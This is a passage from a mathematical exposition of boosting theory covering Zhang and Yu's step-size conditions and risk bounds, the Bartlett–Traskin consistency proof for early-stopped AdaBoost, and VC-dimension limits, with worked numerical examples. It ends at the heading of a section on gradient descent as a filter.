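In boosting, the loss may have no minimum, although optimisation methods are usually analysed by how fast they approach one. In the six-point example, giving each of the three trees that boosting chose a weight of $B/3$ produces an ensemble with 1-norm $B$. It outputs $B/3$ with the correct sign at every training point, so its exponential loss is $e^{-B/3}$. This loss tends to zero as $B$ grows, but no ensemble with finite weights reaches zero.

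Zhang and Yu therefore compare the ensemble $f_k$ with an arbitrary reference ensemble $\bar f$ of 1-norm $B$, and bound how much the empirical risk of $f_k$ exceeds that of $\bar f$. The algorithm does not use the reference, and the bound holds for every reference, so one can afterwards choose the reference that gives the best result. A reference with a larger norm can have a lower empirical risk, but boosting needs more steps to get close to that risk.

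### One round of boosting

Let $A(f)$ be the empirical risk for the logistic and squared losses, and the logarithm of the empirical risk for the exponential loss. Taking the logarithm puts an upper limit on the curvature without changing which step is best. Let $\kappa$ be the largest second derivative of $A$ in the direction of any single base learner. Then $\kappa$ is 1/4 for the logistic loss, 1 for the exponential loss, and 2 for the squared loss.

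We write $f_k$ and $\bar f$ as weighted sums over the same finite list of base learners, with weights $w_g$ and $\bar w_g$. The weights differ in total by $D_k = \sum_g |\bar w_g - w_g|$. This is at most $s_k + B$, because the weights of $f_k$ add up to at most $s_k$ and those of $\bar f$ to $B$. (If the infimum in the definition of the 1-norm is not attained, we can still choose weights whose sums are as close to these values as we like.) The proof has four steps.

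1. For each $g$ in the list, consider the move that shifts the weight of $g$ by $h_k$ in the direction of $\bar w_g$. The greedy search covers all of these moves, so $A(f_{k+1})$ is no larger than the value that any of them would give.
2. A number that is no larger than any member of a list is no larger than any weighted average of the list. Average the moves, giving the move along $g$ the weight $|\bar w_g - w_g|/D_k$.
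3. By Taylor's theorem, each move changes $A$ by at most $h_k$ times the slope in its direction, plus $\kappa h_k^2/2$.
4. In the average, the slopes add up to $1/D_k$ times the slope of $A$ in the direction from $f_k$ to $\bar f$. Because $A$ is convex, this slope is at most $A(\bar f) - A(f_k)$.

Write $\Delta_k = \max(0, A(f_k) - A(\bar f))$ for the shortfall. Combining the four steps and replacing $D_k$ by its upper limit gives

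$$\Delta_{k+1} \;\le\; \Big(1 - \frac{h_k}{s_k + B}\Big)\Delta_k + \frac{\kappa h_k^2}{2}.$$

If $f_k$ is already at least as good as the reference, the search can choose a step of zero, and the shortfall remains zero.

The best single step is at least as good as an average step towards the reference, which covers a fraction $h_k/D_k$ of the distance. With $B = 5$, a cap of 0.01 and weights starting from zero, the first round reduces the shortfall by at least 0.2%, minus an error of at most 0.0000125 under the logistic loss. Once the total step size has reached 45, the guaranteed reduction drops to 0.02% per round, because many of the ensemble's weights may by then be wrong and need to be undone.

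Zhang and Yu allow the search in each round to miss the best possible value by up to a tolerance $\varepsilon_k$, which they add to the error term. This matters in practice because most software grows each tree with a quick heuristic instead of comparing every possible tree.

### Many rounds of boosting

For any $x \ge 0$, $1 - x \le 1/(1+x)$. With $x = h_k/(s_k + B)$, the factor in the one-step inequality is therefore at most $(s_k + B)/(s_{k+1} + B)$. When we multiply these factors over many rounds, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. For an exact search that starts from zero, the result is

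$$\Delta_k \;\le\; \frac{B}{B + s_k}\,\Delta_0 \;+\; \frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{B + s_{j+1}}{B + s_k}\,h_j^2 .$$

The first term is the part of the initial shortfall that remains, which is half when the total step size equals the reference's norm and a tenth when the total is nine times the norm. The second term sums the errors from the individual steps, and those from early rounds count for less as $s_k$ grows.

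The next table gives the bound for the logistic loss and a reference of norm 5. The initial shortfall is at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, because an ensemble that always outputs zero has that loss.

| total step size | initial shortfall left | bound, cap 0.1 | rounds, cap 0.1 | bound, cap 0.01 | rounds, cap 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.347 | 0.394 | 50 | 0.351 | 500 |
| 15 | 0.173 | 0.291 | 150 | 0.185 | 1,500 |
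| 45 | 0.069 | 0.379 | 450 | 0.100 | 4,500 |
| 95 | 0.035 | 0.659 | 950 | 0.097 | 9,500 |

With the larger cap, the bound falls and then rises. The empirical risk can't rise, because each round can take a step of zero, so the ensemble after 450 rounds still satisfies the bound of 0.291 from round 150. But we need a smaller cap and many more rounds to guarantee a smaller shortfall.

The upper bound on empirical risk also depends on the choice of reference. In the six-point example, the three-tree ensemble of norm $B$ has logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-B/3})$. After a total step size of 15 in very small steps, the reference of norm 3 gives a bound of 0.377. The reference of norm 15 fits the sample almost perfectly, but its bound is still 0.350 because boosting's risk may be far above the reference's at that point. A reference of norm 7.5 gives the smallest bound of the three, 0.284.

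### Two conditions on the caps

To make the shortfall vanish for every reference, Zhang and Yu require that

$$\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} h_j = \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} h_j^2 < \infty.$$

Because the caps have an infinite sum, the first term of the bound goes to zero however large $B$ is. If the sum were finite, the ensemble's norm could never exceed it. For example, caps of $i^{-3/2}$ at round $i$ sum to about 2.6, so boosting could not match a reference that needs a norm of 5, even with unlimited rounds and no noise.

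Berná (2026), in *Step-Size Decay and Structural Stagnation in Greedy Sparse Learning*, works out a noiseless example in which the target combines two base learners. The algorithm is related to boosting, but it multiplies the old ensemble by $1 - h_k$ before adding $h_k g_k$. Suppose the two learners are uncorrelated, their weights in the target are 0.6 and 0.4, and the step at round $k$ is $1/k^2$. The first round finds the larger component and leaves the ensemble's 1-norm 0.4 short of the target's. Later rounds can close at most half of this gap, because the product of $1 - 1/k^2$ over all rounds from the second onwards is one half. The length of the residual therefore never drops below 0.14, while the target's length is 0.72. The paper's theorem doesn't cover boosting itself, where the old ensemble keeps its weights, but a finite total step size limits the norm there too.

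The second condition controls the accumulated errors. For a late enough round $j$, the squared caps after it add up to almost nothing. The errors made before $j$ have a finite total, and the factor $(B + s_j)/(B + s_k)$ shrinks their contribution to zero as training continues. Zhang and Yu explain the condition as a guard against oscillation. Later steps must correct a large step in a poor direction, and they can overshoot if they are also large. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and with some losses a line search satisfies it automatically.

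Caps of the form $i^{-a}$ meet both conditions when $a$ is above 1/2 and at most 1, but the choice of $a$ greatly affects how many rounds are needed. With Zhang and Yu's $a = 2/3$, the total step size reaches 45 after about 4,000 rounds. With $a = 1$, it grows only like the logarithm of the number of rounds and would take about $2 \times 10^{19}$ rounds to reach 45.

A constant cap $h$ violates the second condition, but it can still work if $h$ shrinks as the planned number of rounds $k$ grows, so that $kh$ goes to infinity while $kh^2$ goes to zero. Gradient descent needs only step sizes that sum to infinity. Paik and colleagues show that for a convex, $L$-smooth loss with step sizes of at most $1/L$, the loss then approaches its infimum. Their inequality has no error term that accumulates, because each step of that size lowers the loss by a guaranteed amount.

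In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) use boosting to correct an existing predictor until its errors average nearly zero within many subgroups and ranges of predicted values. They note that their assumptions differ from Zhang and Yu's. Their convergence theorem assumes that the predictors themselves converge, which a finite total step size would guarantee, whereas under Zhang and Yu's conditions only the empirical risk has to converge. When no finite ensemble attains the infimum of that risk, as in the six-point example, the weights have to keep growing.

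### When no small reference exists

If every ensemble that fits the data well has a large norm, the bound on the shortfall is weak. Mukherjee, Rudin and Schapire (2011), in *The Rate of Convergence of AdaBoost*, prove that the shortfall itself can be large in this case, so a better proof would not remove the problem.

Suppose a sample of $m$ examples contains two with the same input and opposite labels. AdaBoost's average exponential loss starts at 1 and never rises, so the ensemble's output at that input must stay between $-\ln m$ and $\ln m$. Outside that range, one of the two examples would have a loss above $m$. If the base learners output $\pm 1$ there, each step changes the ensemble's output by the full step size, so no step can exceed $2 \ln m$. An ensemble of norm $N$ therefore takes at least $N/(2\ln m)$ rounds to build.

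Mukherjee and colleagues then construct samples in which $N$ has to be enormous, using base learners that can also output zero. Apart from the contradictory pair, each example has one base learner that classifies it correctly. In a fixed ordering of the examples, that learner is wrong on all the earlier examples and outputs zero on all the later ones. Its weight must exceed the sum of the later learners' weights, so the weights double with each step back through the order. With 20 examples, bringing the loss to within 0.01 of its infimum of 0.1 requires a 1-norm of more than 900,000, and AdaBoost needs more than 150,000 rounds. No stopping time gives both a low empirical risk and a small complexity term on such a sample.

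The comparison also works without caps when a good reference of moderate norm exists. Zhang and Yu's technique needs a limit on each step, which AdaBoost does not have, but Mukherjee and colleagues prove that AdaBoost comes within $\varepsilon$ of the loss of any reference of norm $B$ in at most $13B^6/\varepsilon^5$ rounds, or 20 billion for $B = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. For a variant that scales the ensemble down whenever this lowers the loss, they prove a bound of $3B^2/\varepsilon$, or 750 rounds for the same values. They found that the scaling never happened in their experiments, so the two algorithms were identical, and they conjecture that a bound of order $B^2/\varepsilon$ also holds for AdaBoost.

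### The consistency theorem

The identity that splits the excess risk into three parts now has a bound for each part. If boosting stops at round $k$ with a 1-norm of at most $\beta$, then for every reference $\bar f$ of norm $B$,

$$E\,Q(f_k) - Q(\bar f) \;\le\; 2\gamma(\beta)\,\beta\,R_m(S) + \frac{\phi(-B)}{\sqrt m} + \sup\big[\hat Q(f_k) - \hat Q(\bar f)\big],$$

where the supremum is over all possible samples. The first term is the bound on the complexity term, and the second covers the comparison gap. The supremum causes no trouble, because the multi-step bound is the same for every sample. It depends on the caps, which Zhang and Yu fix in advance, and on $\kappa$, which depends only on the loss. So it also holds when the stopping time depends on the data.

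For a fixed reference, the first term vanishes as $m$ grows if the limit $\beta_m$ on the norm grows slowly enough. The second vanishes because $B$ is fixed, and the third because the number of rounds goes to infinity while the caps meet the two conditions. In the limit, the expected risk is therefore no higher than $Q(\bar f)$. This holds for every reference, so the risk converges to the infimum over all ensembles. The reference has to be fixed before $m$ grows, because a reference whose risk is close to the infimum may have a huge norm, and the theorem doesn't specify how large $m$ must be before boosting does about as well.

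If weighted sums of base learners can approximate every continuous function, the infimum of the risk over ensembles equals the Bayes risk, and the classification error also converges to the Bayes error. Zhang and Yu give two examples of such base classes: the indicator functions of corner-shaped regions and the units of a two-layer neural network. One-split trees also qualify when there is only one feature. With several features, a sum of one-split trees is a sum of single-feature functions, so it can't represent a label that depends on whether two features have the same sign. Boosting is then consistent only in the weaker sense that it approaches the best sum of that kind.

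A second version of the theorem fixes the stopping round from $m$ alone. The caps must meet both conditions, and the stopping round $k_m$ must go to infinity slowly enough for the sum of the caps to obey the growth condition for the loss. For the squared loss, a sum of $m^{1/6}$ grows slowly enough. With caps of $i^{-2/3}$, boosting would then stop after 13 rounds for 10,000 examples, 71 rounds for a million, and 511 for 100 million. But consistency only concerns the limit, so a sum of $10\,m^{1/6}$ also gives consistency, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either sum. With the larger sum, the same caps and 10,000 examples, boosting would stop after about 4,300 rounds instead of 13.

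Ye and Li started from a linear predictor and corrected it with trees. They tested stopping at total step sizes of order $m^{1/4}$ and $m^{1/6}$, stopping by three-fold cross-validation, and stopping once the error on held-out data had not improved for some time. Cross-validation performed well throughout. The held-out rule did slightly worse, which they attribute to the extra data it uses for monitoring. The best stopping point came at nearly the same total step size across a range of individual step sizes. This agrees with a bound in which the total step size controls both the norm and the progress of the optimisation.

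Wu and colleagues reported a comparable result for gradient descent in 2025. With an ideal stopping time, the risk approaches the Bayes risk in every logistic regression problem whose labels follow a logistic model.

### A rate for the logistic loss

For one case Zhang and Yu give a simple bound for finite samples. Assume the logistic loss, a start from zero, a constant cap of at most $1/\sqrt m$ and a base class with $R_m(S) \le C_S/\sqrt m$. If boosting stops when the caps add up to $\beta$, then for every reference of norm $B$,

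$$E\,Q(f_k) - Q(\bar f) \;\le\; \frac{(2C_S + 1)\,\beta}{\sqrt m} + \frac{B + 1}{\sqrt m} + \frac{B}{B + \beta}.$$

The $2C_S$ in the first term comes from the complexity term, and the 1 comes from the accumulated errors of the steps. The second term bounds the comparison gap, and the third is what remains of the initial shortfall.

With $C_S = 1$, $B = 5$ and 10,000 examples, the bound is $0.03\beta + 0.06 + 5/(5 + \beta)$. It is smallest where $(5 + \beta)^2 = 5/0.03$, which gives $\beta \approx 7.9$, or about 790 rounds with a cap of 0.01.

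| $m$ | best $\beta$ | rounds at cap $1/\sqrt m$ | complexity term | step errors | comparison gap | initial shortfall left | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.9 | 791 | 0.158 | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.387 | 0.68 |
| 1,000,000 | 35.8 | 35,825 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.006 | 0.122 | 0.24 |
| 100,000,000 | 124.1 | 1.24 million | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.08 |

With 10,000 examples, the guarantee is almost worthless. An ensemble that always outputs zero has a logistic loss of 0.693, and a reference of norm 5 has a loss of at least 0.007 on every example, so the guaranteed risk is below 0.693 only if the reference predicts practically every input correctly with nearly full confidence. With fewer than 225 examples, the bound is smallest at $\beta = 0$, which would mean not training at all.

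The value $C_S = 1$ is also optimistic. The bound for one-split trees on ten features was $R_m(S) \le 0.05$ at $m = 10{,}000$, which corresponds to $C_S = 5$ and raises the total to 0.99.

The rate follows from balancing a term that grows like $\beta/\sqrt m$ against one that shrinks like $B/\beta$. The best $\beta$ is then of order $\sqrt B\, m^{1/4}$, and the excess risk is of order $\sqrt B\, m^{-1/4}$. Halving the excess therefore takes about sixteen times as much data. In the example, guaranteeing an excess of 0.1 takes about 34 million examples, and guaranteeing 0.01 takes about 360 billion. The rate proves that the excess vanishes and correctly implies that targets that need a larger norm are harder to learn, but it is useless for predicting how well boosting will do on a given dataset.

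### Why the bound is so loose

Zhang and Yu do not claim that their rates are optimal, and they name several places where their analysis may lose accuracy. We can estimate some of these losses for 10,000 examples and $B = 5$.

The simplest reason the logistic bound is loose is that it rounds both $\ln 2$ and the curvature of 1/4 up to 1 and allows for an inexact search. With the exact values, a perfect search and a very small cap, the total falls from 0.68 to 0.48.

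A larger loss occurs in the optimisation half, where the proof replaces the distance $D_k$ between the two sets of weights with its worst-case value, $s_k + B$, which occurs when nothing the algorithm has added so far is part of the reference. If every step moved directly towards the reference, the distance would shrink by $h_k at each round. The same one-step inequality would then reduce the shortfall almost to zero by a total step size of 5, where the general bound still allows half of it to remain. Stopping there would give a bound of about 0.15 on the excess risk. Real runs of boosting probably lie between the two extremes, since the greedy choice depends on the sample and not on any particular reference. For gradient descent, Paik and colleagues avoid part of this loss by keeping the distance between the current weights and the reference in their inequality.

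The statistical half is loose for a different reason. It has to hold for every ensemble in the norm ball, and Zhang and Yu use the simplest version of the Rademacher argument. More refined versions, which focus on low-risk ensembles, can give faster rates. They also fix $\beta$ from the sample size alone. A bound using the norm the ensemble actually reached would be tighter whenever that norm was well below the sum of the caps, but Zhang and Yu wanted a worst-case guarantee that did not depend on the data.

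Later results confirm that early stopping can achieve faster rates than $m^{-1/4}$. For exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies the weights at each iteration instead of adding to them, Paik and colleagues bound the excess risk by roughly $\sqrt{b \ln d/m}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $b$ limits the size of the reference. Halving this bound takes four times as much data, compared with sixteen times as much at the $m^{-1/4}$ rate. Su and colleagues' stopping rule for squared-loss boosting also has a faster rate under the conditions described earlier.

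The 1-norm may also be the wrong measure for boosting, a possibility that Zhang and Yu raise when they mention sparsity.

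## The view that stopping limits the number of base learners

After $k$ rounds of boosting, the ensemble contains at most $k$ base learners, however large their weights are. A vote among a few simple classifiers can produce only a limited number of labellings, so stopping early limits how much noise the ensemble can fit. Freund and Schapire took this view in 1997. In 2007, Peter Bartlett and Mikhail Traskin used it to prove that AdaBoost with a line search and no limit on step size is consistent if it stops early enough.

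### The VC dimension of a vote

Suppose that the base class has VC dimension $d \ge 2$. Freund and Schapire prove that the weighted votes among $k$ of its members have VC dimension at most

$$2(d+1)(k+1)\log_2\big(e(k+1)\big).$$

They treat the ensemble as a small neural network, in which the $k$ base learners form one layer and a single threshold unit adds up their outputs. The VC dimensions of the units add up to less than $W = (k+1)(d+1)$. By a theorem of Baum and Haussler, the network can produce at most $(e(k+1)n/W)^W$ labellings of $n$ points. This limit grows like a power of $n$, while the number of possible labellings, $2^n$, doubles with each extra point. When $n$ reaches the bound above, $2^n$ is larger than the limit, so the network can't produce every labelling.

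For one-split trees on a line, where $d = 2$, the VC bound is 324 after 10 rounds and 4,909 after 100. It doesn't depend on the weights, so it ranks ensembles differently from the 1-norm. The runs of 50 and 5,000 rounds compared earlier have the same limit on the 1-norm, but their VC bounds are 2,177 and about 412,000. Multiplying every weight by 100 multiplies the 1-norm by 100 but leaves the VC bound unchanged, because the sign of every output stays the same.

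Freund and Schapire suggest using the bound to choose the stopping time. By a theorem of Vladimir Vapnik, a class of VC dimension $D$ has, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no classifier whose training error and true error differ by more than

$$2\sqrt{\frac{D\,(\ln(2m/D) + 1) + \ln(9/\delta)}{m}}.$$

One can add this gap to the training error after each round and keep the ensemble with the smallest sum. Suppose every base learner beats guessing by 0.1, so the training error is at most $e^{-0.02k}$, and again $d = 2$. With a million examples and 95% confidence, the sum is smallest after about 125 rounds, where it is 0.50, the error rate of guessing. With 100 million examples, it is smallest after about 240 rounds, at 0.084. Freund and Schapire warn that the bound may be much larger than the actual error and so lead to stopping far too early, and they suggest using held-out data as a simple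 alternative. They also mention early experiments where the test error was still falling, or at least not rising, after hundreds of rounds.

### AdaBoost without step caps

The VC bound limits the gap between training and test error but doesn't show that the test error approaches the Bayes error as the sample size $m$ grows. Bartlett and Traskin (2007) prove in *AdaBoost is Consistent* that it does if AdaBoost stops after $m^{1-\varepsilon}$ rounds, for any fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. They assume that the base class has finite VC dimension and that ensembles can bring the exponential risk arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value. Trees with one more leaf than there are features meet both conditions for every distribution.

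AdaBoost minimises a loss on real-valued outputs, so Bartlett and Traskin need a measure of capacity for real-valued functions. They use the pseudo-dimension, which extends the VC dimension. Attach a threshold to each of $n$ points, and ask whether, for every subset of the points, some function in the class exceeds the thresholds at exactly the points in that subset. The pseudo-dimension is the largest $n$ for which thresholds of this kind exist. For sums of $k$ base learners it is at most

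$$2(d+1)(k+1)\log_2\frac{2(k+1)}{\ln 2},$$

which is about 4,960 for $d = 2$ and $k = 100$, barely more than the bound for votes.

A small pseudo-dimension is not enough on its own, because the exponential loss has no upper limit. An ensemble of only a few base learners can still have huge weights, and then a huge loss on inputs that the sample happened to miss. Bartlett and Traskin avoid this by clipping the output after training. They replace every value above a limit $\zeta$ with $\zeta$ and every value below $-\zeta$ with $-\zeta$. Clipping doesn't change the sign of any output, so the clipped ensemble classifies every input exactly as the original does. Its loss never exceeds $e^{\zeta}$, and neither does the slope of the loss. For the clipped sums of $k$ base learners, they prove that

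$$E\sup_f \big|Q(f) - \hat Q(f)\big| \;\le\; C\,\zeta e^{\zeta}\sqrt{\frac{(d+1)(k+1)\log_2\frac{2(k+1)}{\ln 2}}{m}},$$

where $C$ is about 53. No bound on the ensemble's weights appears here. If $\zeta = c\ln m$ and $k = m^{1-\varepsilon}$, the right-hand side is of order $m^{c-\varepsilon/2}$ apart from logarithmic factors, and it vanishes when $c$ is below $\varepsilon/2$.

Clipping removes the difficulty that made the norm argument restrictive for the exponential loss. In the earlier example with 10,000 examples, a confident mistake on a region of probability $1/m$ added 1 to the risk. With outputs clipped at $\tfrac14\ln m = 2.3$, the same mistake adds 0.001.

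Clipping lowers the loss on points the ensemble gets confidently wrong and raises it to at most $e^{-\zeta} = m^{-c}$ on points it gets confidently right, so the empirical risk rises by at most $m^{-c}$. In the six-point example, clipping the three-round ensemble at 0.7 raises the empirical risk from 0.465 to 0.503. This increase of 0.038 is well below the bound of $e^{-0.7} = 0.497$.

This bound, like the norm bound, is far too loose for samples of ordinary size. With 10,000 examples, 100 rounds, $d = 2$ and a clipping limit of only 1, the bound is 72, and it takes about 200 million examples to bring it down to 0.5.

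### A slow guarantee of fit

Bartlett and Traskin still have to show that AdaBoost fits the sample well enough within $m^{1-\varepsilon}$ rounds. Zhang and Yu's argument for this relies on caps on the step size or a positive lower bound on the curvature of the loss, and AdaBoost has neither. Bartlett and Traskin instead adapt an argument from Bickel, Ritov and Zakai's *Some Theory for Generalized Boosting Algorithms* (2006).

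When base learners output $\pm 1$, the second derivative of the exponential risk in the direction of any base learner equals the risk itself. Let $q$ be the empirical risk of a reference ensemble $\bar f$ of 1-norm $B$. As long as AdaBoost's empirical risk is above $q$, this second derivative lies between $q$ and 1. For an exact search that starts from zero, the proof has four steps.

1. A line search with step $\alpha$ lowers the risk by at least $q\alpha^2/2$. The risk can fall by at most $1 - q$ before it reaches $q$, so the squared steps add up to at most $2(1-q)/q$.
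2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the steps themselves then add up to at most $\sqrt{2k(1-q)/q}$ after $k$ rounds. The ensemble's distance from $\bar f$ grows no faster than $\sqrt k$.
3. By convexity, some base learner offers a slope at least as large as the shortfall divided by this distance. The line search therefore takes a step of at least $\sqrt q$ times that ratio.
4. The squared steps thus add up to at least the squared shortfall times a sum that behaves like $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$, which grows like $\ln k$. Their total has a fixed limit, so the shortfall must shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\ln k}$.

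Written out, the bound on the shortfall is

$$\sqrt{\frac{8(1-q)^2}{q^3}}\;\left[\ln\left(1 + \frac{2(1-q)k}{q B^2}\right)\right]^{-1/2}.$$

For a reference with an empirical risk of 0.5 and a norm of 2, the initial shortfall is 0.5, and the bound takes about $10^{28}$ rounds to fall below that. Bickel and colleagues called the same logarithmic rate "so slow as to be essentially useless."

This step determines the theorem's rate, because the shortfall shrinks like $(\ln m)^{-1/2}$, while the complexity and clipping terms shrink like powers of $m$. The excess classification error is at most the square root of twice the excess exponential risk, so Bartlett and Traskin obtain a rate of $(\ln m)^{-1/4}$, provided that the base class can approximate the best predictor quickly enough. Halving a quantity of this order requires multiplying $\ln m$ by 16, for example by increasing the sample from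 10,000 to $10^{64}$ examples.

Later work has greatly improved the rate. Mukherjee and colleagues presented their 2011 convergence bound partly as a replacement for the logarithmic one. They argue that if AdaBoost's weights stay close to a good reference, some base learner must have a large edge over guessing, so the loss falls quickly. The weights can move far away only through large steps, which also lower the loss quickly. For a reference of norm 2, their bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.1 after 83 million rounds.

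Telgarsky (2013), in *Boosting with the Logistic Loss is Consistent*, reports that Schapire and Freund's 2012 textbook reaches a rate of roughly $m^{-1/9}$ by stopping after $m^{5/9}$ rounds. These exponents follow from balancing Mukherjee and colleagues' bound against the complexity term. Their bound on the shortfall from a fixed reference after $k$ rounds is of order $k^{-1/5}$. With the best clipping limit, the complexity term and the error from clipping are of order $(k/m)^{1/4}$. The two orders are equal at $k = m^{5/9}$, which gives $m^{-1/9}$. For 10,000 examples, this means stopping after about 167 rounds. At this rate, halving the guaranteed excess takes 512 times as much data.

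### Where a norm still enters

Bartlett and Traskin limit the 1-norm of the references, though they need no such limit on AdaBoost's ensemble. For each sample size $m$, they choose a reference whose 1-norm is at most $c\ln m$, with $c$ below one half. Its exponential loss never exceeds $m^{c}$ on any example, so its average loss on the sample stays close to its risk. The reference's norm $B$ also appears in the convergence bound, since AdaBoost takes longer to match the loss of a reference with a larger norm. The limit grows slowly enough with $m$ to control both effects, while the references approach the lowest possible exponential risk.

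AdaBoost's own weights can grow much larger than this. With $q = 0.5$, the second step of the convergence proof allows the step sizes to sum to as much as $\sqrt{2k}$, which is about 45 after 1,000 rounds. A sample of 10,000 examples with $\varepsilon = \tfrac14$ permits that many rounds, but $\ln m$ is only 9.2. Zhang and Yu's complexity term for the exponential loss would be useless at a norm of 45, so counting base learners covers runs that the norm argument can't.

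The references need even smaller norms when the labels contain no noise, because the lowest exponential risk is then zero and the curvature near it disappears. Bartlett and Traskin therefore limit the norm to $c \ln\ln m$ with $c$ below 1/6, which is less than 0.44 for a million examples. AdaBoost's stopping time remains $m^{1-\varepsilon}$. The same stopping time works for the squared loss, but their convergence argument fails for the logistic loss because that loss can be almost flat.

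### Two earlier proofs for AdaBoost

Two earlier consistency results for AdaBoost make stronger assumptions than Bartlett and Traskin's. In *Process Consistency for AdaBoost*, Jiang (2004) notes that running AdaBoost forever can be suboptimal. He proves that for each sample size there is a round at which the expected classification error is close to the Bayes error, and that the difference vanishes as the sample grows.

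Jiang compares AdaBoost on the sample with an ideal version that has access to the whole distribution. Leo Breiman had shown that the ideal version converges to the best output, $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Jiang shows by induction that at any fixed round, the two versions choose nearly the same base learner and step size once the sample is large enough. If the number of rounds then grows slowly enough with $m$, AdaBoost on the sample stays close to the ideal version through the last round. The proof doesn't specify how slowly, so it gives no stopping rule. Both measures of capacity appear in its error term, where the exponential of the ideal version's total step size multiplies a square root containing the number of rounds times the VC dimension.

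Jiang assumes that the inputs have a density on the unit cube and that $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is continuous there. The second condition keeps $p$ away from 0 and 1, so every input must have some label noise.

Bickel and colleagues also follow the ideal version, for a wider range of losses. They show that the data can determine the stopping time, for example through a held-out sample. For the squared error, they cite a result that choosing a round this way does nearly as well as knowing the best round in advance, because the held-out sample only has to be large relative to the logarithm of the number of candidate rounds. They assume that the curvature of the loss is bounded above and below along the ideal path. They also assume that the weights after each number of rounds stay within a limit that does not depend on the sample size, which again brings in a norm.

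| proof | main assumptions on the data | main assumptions on the base class | stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang | inputs have a density on the unit cube; $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is continuous | finite VC dimension; compact; sums can approximate any square-integrable function | exists, but unknown |
| Bickel and colleagues | limits on curvature and on the size of the weights | compact; finitely many narrow bands cover it | chosen from the data |
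| Bartlett and Traskin | none beyond independent draws | finite VC dimension; sums can approach the lowest exponential risk | $m^{1-\varepsilon}$ |

### Between $m^{1-\varepsilon}$ and $m^2 \ln m$ rounds

Bartlett and Traskin did not know whether AdaBoost could run for more than $m^{1-\varepsilon}$ rounds and still be consistent. They cite results showing that, for some base classes, AdaBoost fits the entire sample after about $m^2\ln m$ rounds. An ensemble that fits every noisy label in this way isn't consistent in general. For $m = 10{,}000$ examples and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $m^{1-\varepsilon}$ is 6,310 rounds and $m^2\ln m$ is about 920 million.

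Bickel and colleagues prove a slightly smaller limit, of order $m^2$, for any base class that can isolate single training points. One-split trees on a line can do this, because the average of two of them can equal 1 at one training point and 0 at all the others. If AdaBoost misclassifies that point, the exponential risk has a slope of at least $1/m$ in the direction of one of the two trees. The curvature is at most 1, so a line search lowers the risk by at least $1/(2m^2)$. The risk starts at 1, so AdaBoost can have training errors in at most $2m^2$ rounds. For the six-point example this limit is 72 rounds, and AdaBoost fitted the sample after three.

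We can also estimate the fewest rounds AdaBoost needs to fit a noisy sample. Suppose there is one feature, and each label has a 1/6 probability of being flipped. Neighbouring labels then differ with probability $2 \times \tfrac16 \times \tfrac56 = 0.278$, except across the true threshold. A sum of $k$ one-split trees changes sign at most $k$ times, so with 10,000 examples AdaBoost needs at least about 2,780 rounds to fit every label, and at most 200 million. Since the minimum is proportional to the sample size $m$, AdaBoost can't fit all the noise within $m^{1-\varepsilon}$ rounds once the sample is large.

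With one-split trees, counting base learners gives no useful bound once boosting has run for $m$ rounds on $m$ distinct training points, because a sum of $m$ such trees can produce any outputs on those points. A proof for longer runs would have to use the fact that AdaBoost reaches only some of these sums. The count also goes up when boosting picks the same base learner again, although this only changes that learner's weight. Bickel and colleagues study a cautious form of squared-loss boosting that picks from a small finite set and enlarges the set in stages. It can take on the order of $m\ln m$ steps and still reach the best possible rate for many smooth targets, because the size of the set limits its capacity.

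Consistency proofs published since 2007 have mostly kept the earlier limit on the number of rounds. *A theory of multiclass boosting* (2011) uses $\sqrt m$ rounds for an algorithm identical to AdaBoost when there are two classes. Telgarsky allows $m^a$ rounds with $a$ below 1 for the logistic loss. *Robust and Efficient Boosting Method using the Conditional Risk* (2018) applies Bartlett and Traskin's rule to a variant that estimates how reliable each label is. *On Subagging Boosted Probit Model Trees* (2023) relies on the same limit for an average of boosted ensembles.

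Results that go beyond $m^{1-\varepsilon}$ rounds assume that label noise is absent or rare. Chinot, Kuchelmeister and colleagues (2021), in *AdaBoost and robust one-bit compressed sensing*, study a variant with small steps in which each base learner is a single feature. There are at least as many features as examples, up to a constant, and a weighted sum of the features with a small 1-norm determines the true label. An adversary may flip some of the labels. After about $m$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, the variant fits every label, including the flipped ones. For Gaussian features, its error is still at most of order

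$$\left(\frac{(s + r)\,(\ln p)^c}{m}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $r$ is the number of flipped labels, $p$ is here the number of features, $s$ limits the squared 1-norm of the true weights, and $c$ is a constant. The error vanishes only if the share of flipped labels does. With a fixed share of noise, the bound says nothing about consistency.

Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, assumes that some base learner always beats guessing by at least $\gamma$, however AdaBoost weights the sample. After $\ln(m)/\gamma^2$ rounds or any larger number, the classification error is then at most of order

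$$\frac{d\,\ln(m\gamma^2/d)}{m\gamma^2} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of rounds doesn't appear in the bound, so under this assumption AdaBoost can run for $m^2$ rounds or more without losing the guarantee. But if a fixed share of the labels is noise, the error can't fall below the Bayes error, and the bound then forces $\gamma$ to shrink at least as fast as $\sqrt{d/m}$. In that case $\ln(m)/\gamma^2$ is at least of order $m\ln m$, which is already past Bartlett and Traskin's limit, and the bound no longer guarantees a small error. For labels with a fixed rate of noise, the range that Bartlett and Traskin left open in 2007 still appears to be open.

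## The view that stopping holds back slowly learned components

For the squared loss, we can calculate exactly what gradient descent has fitted at any step, instead of bounding the set of functions it could have reached. The training labels split into separate components, and gradient descent fits each at its own rate. Stopping early leaves the slow components mostly unfitted, and noise usually outweighs signal in those components.

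### Gradient descent as a filter

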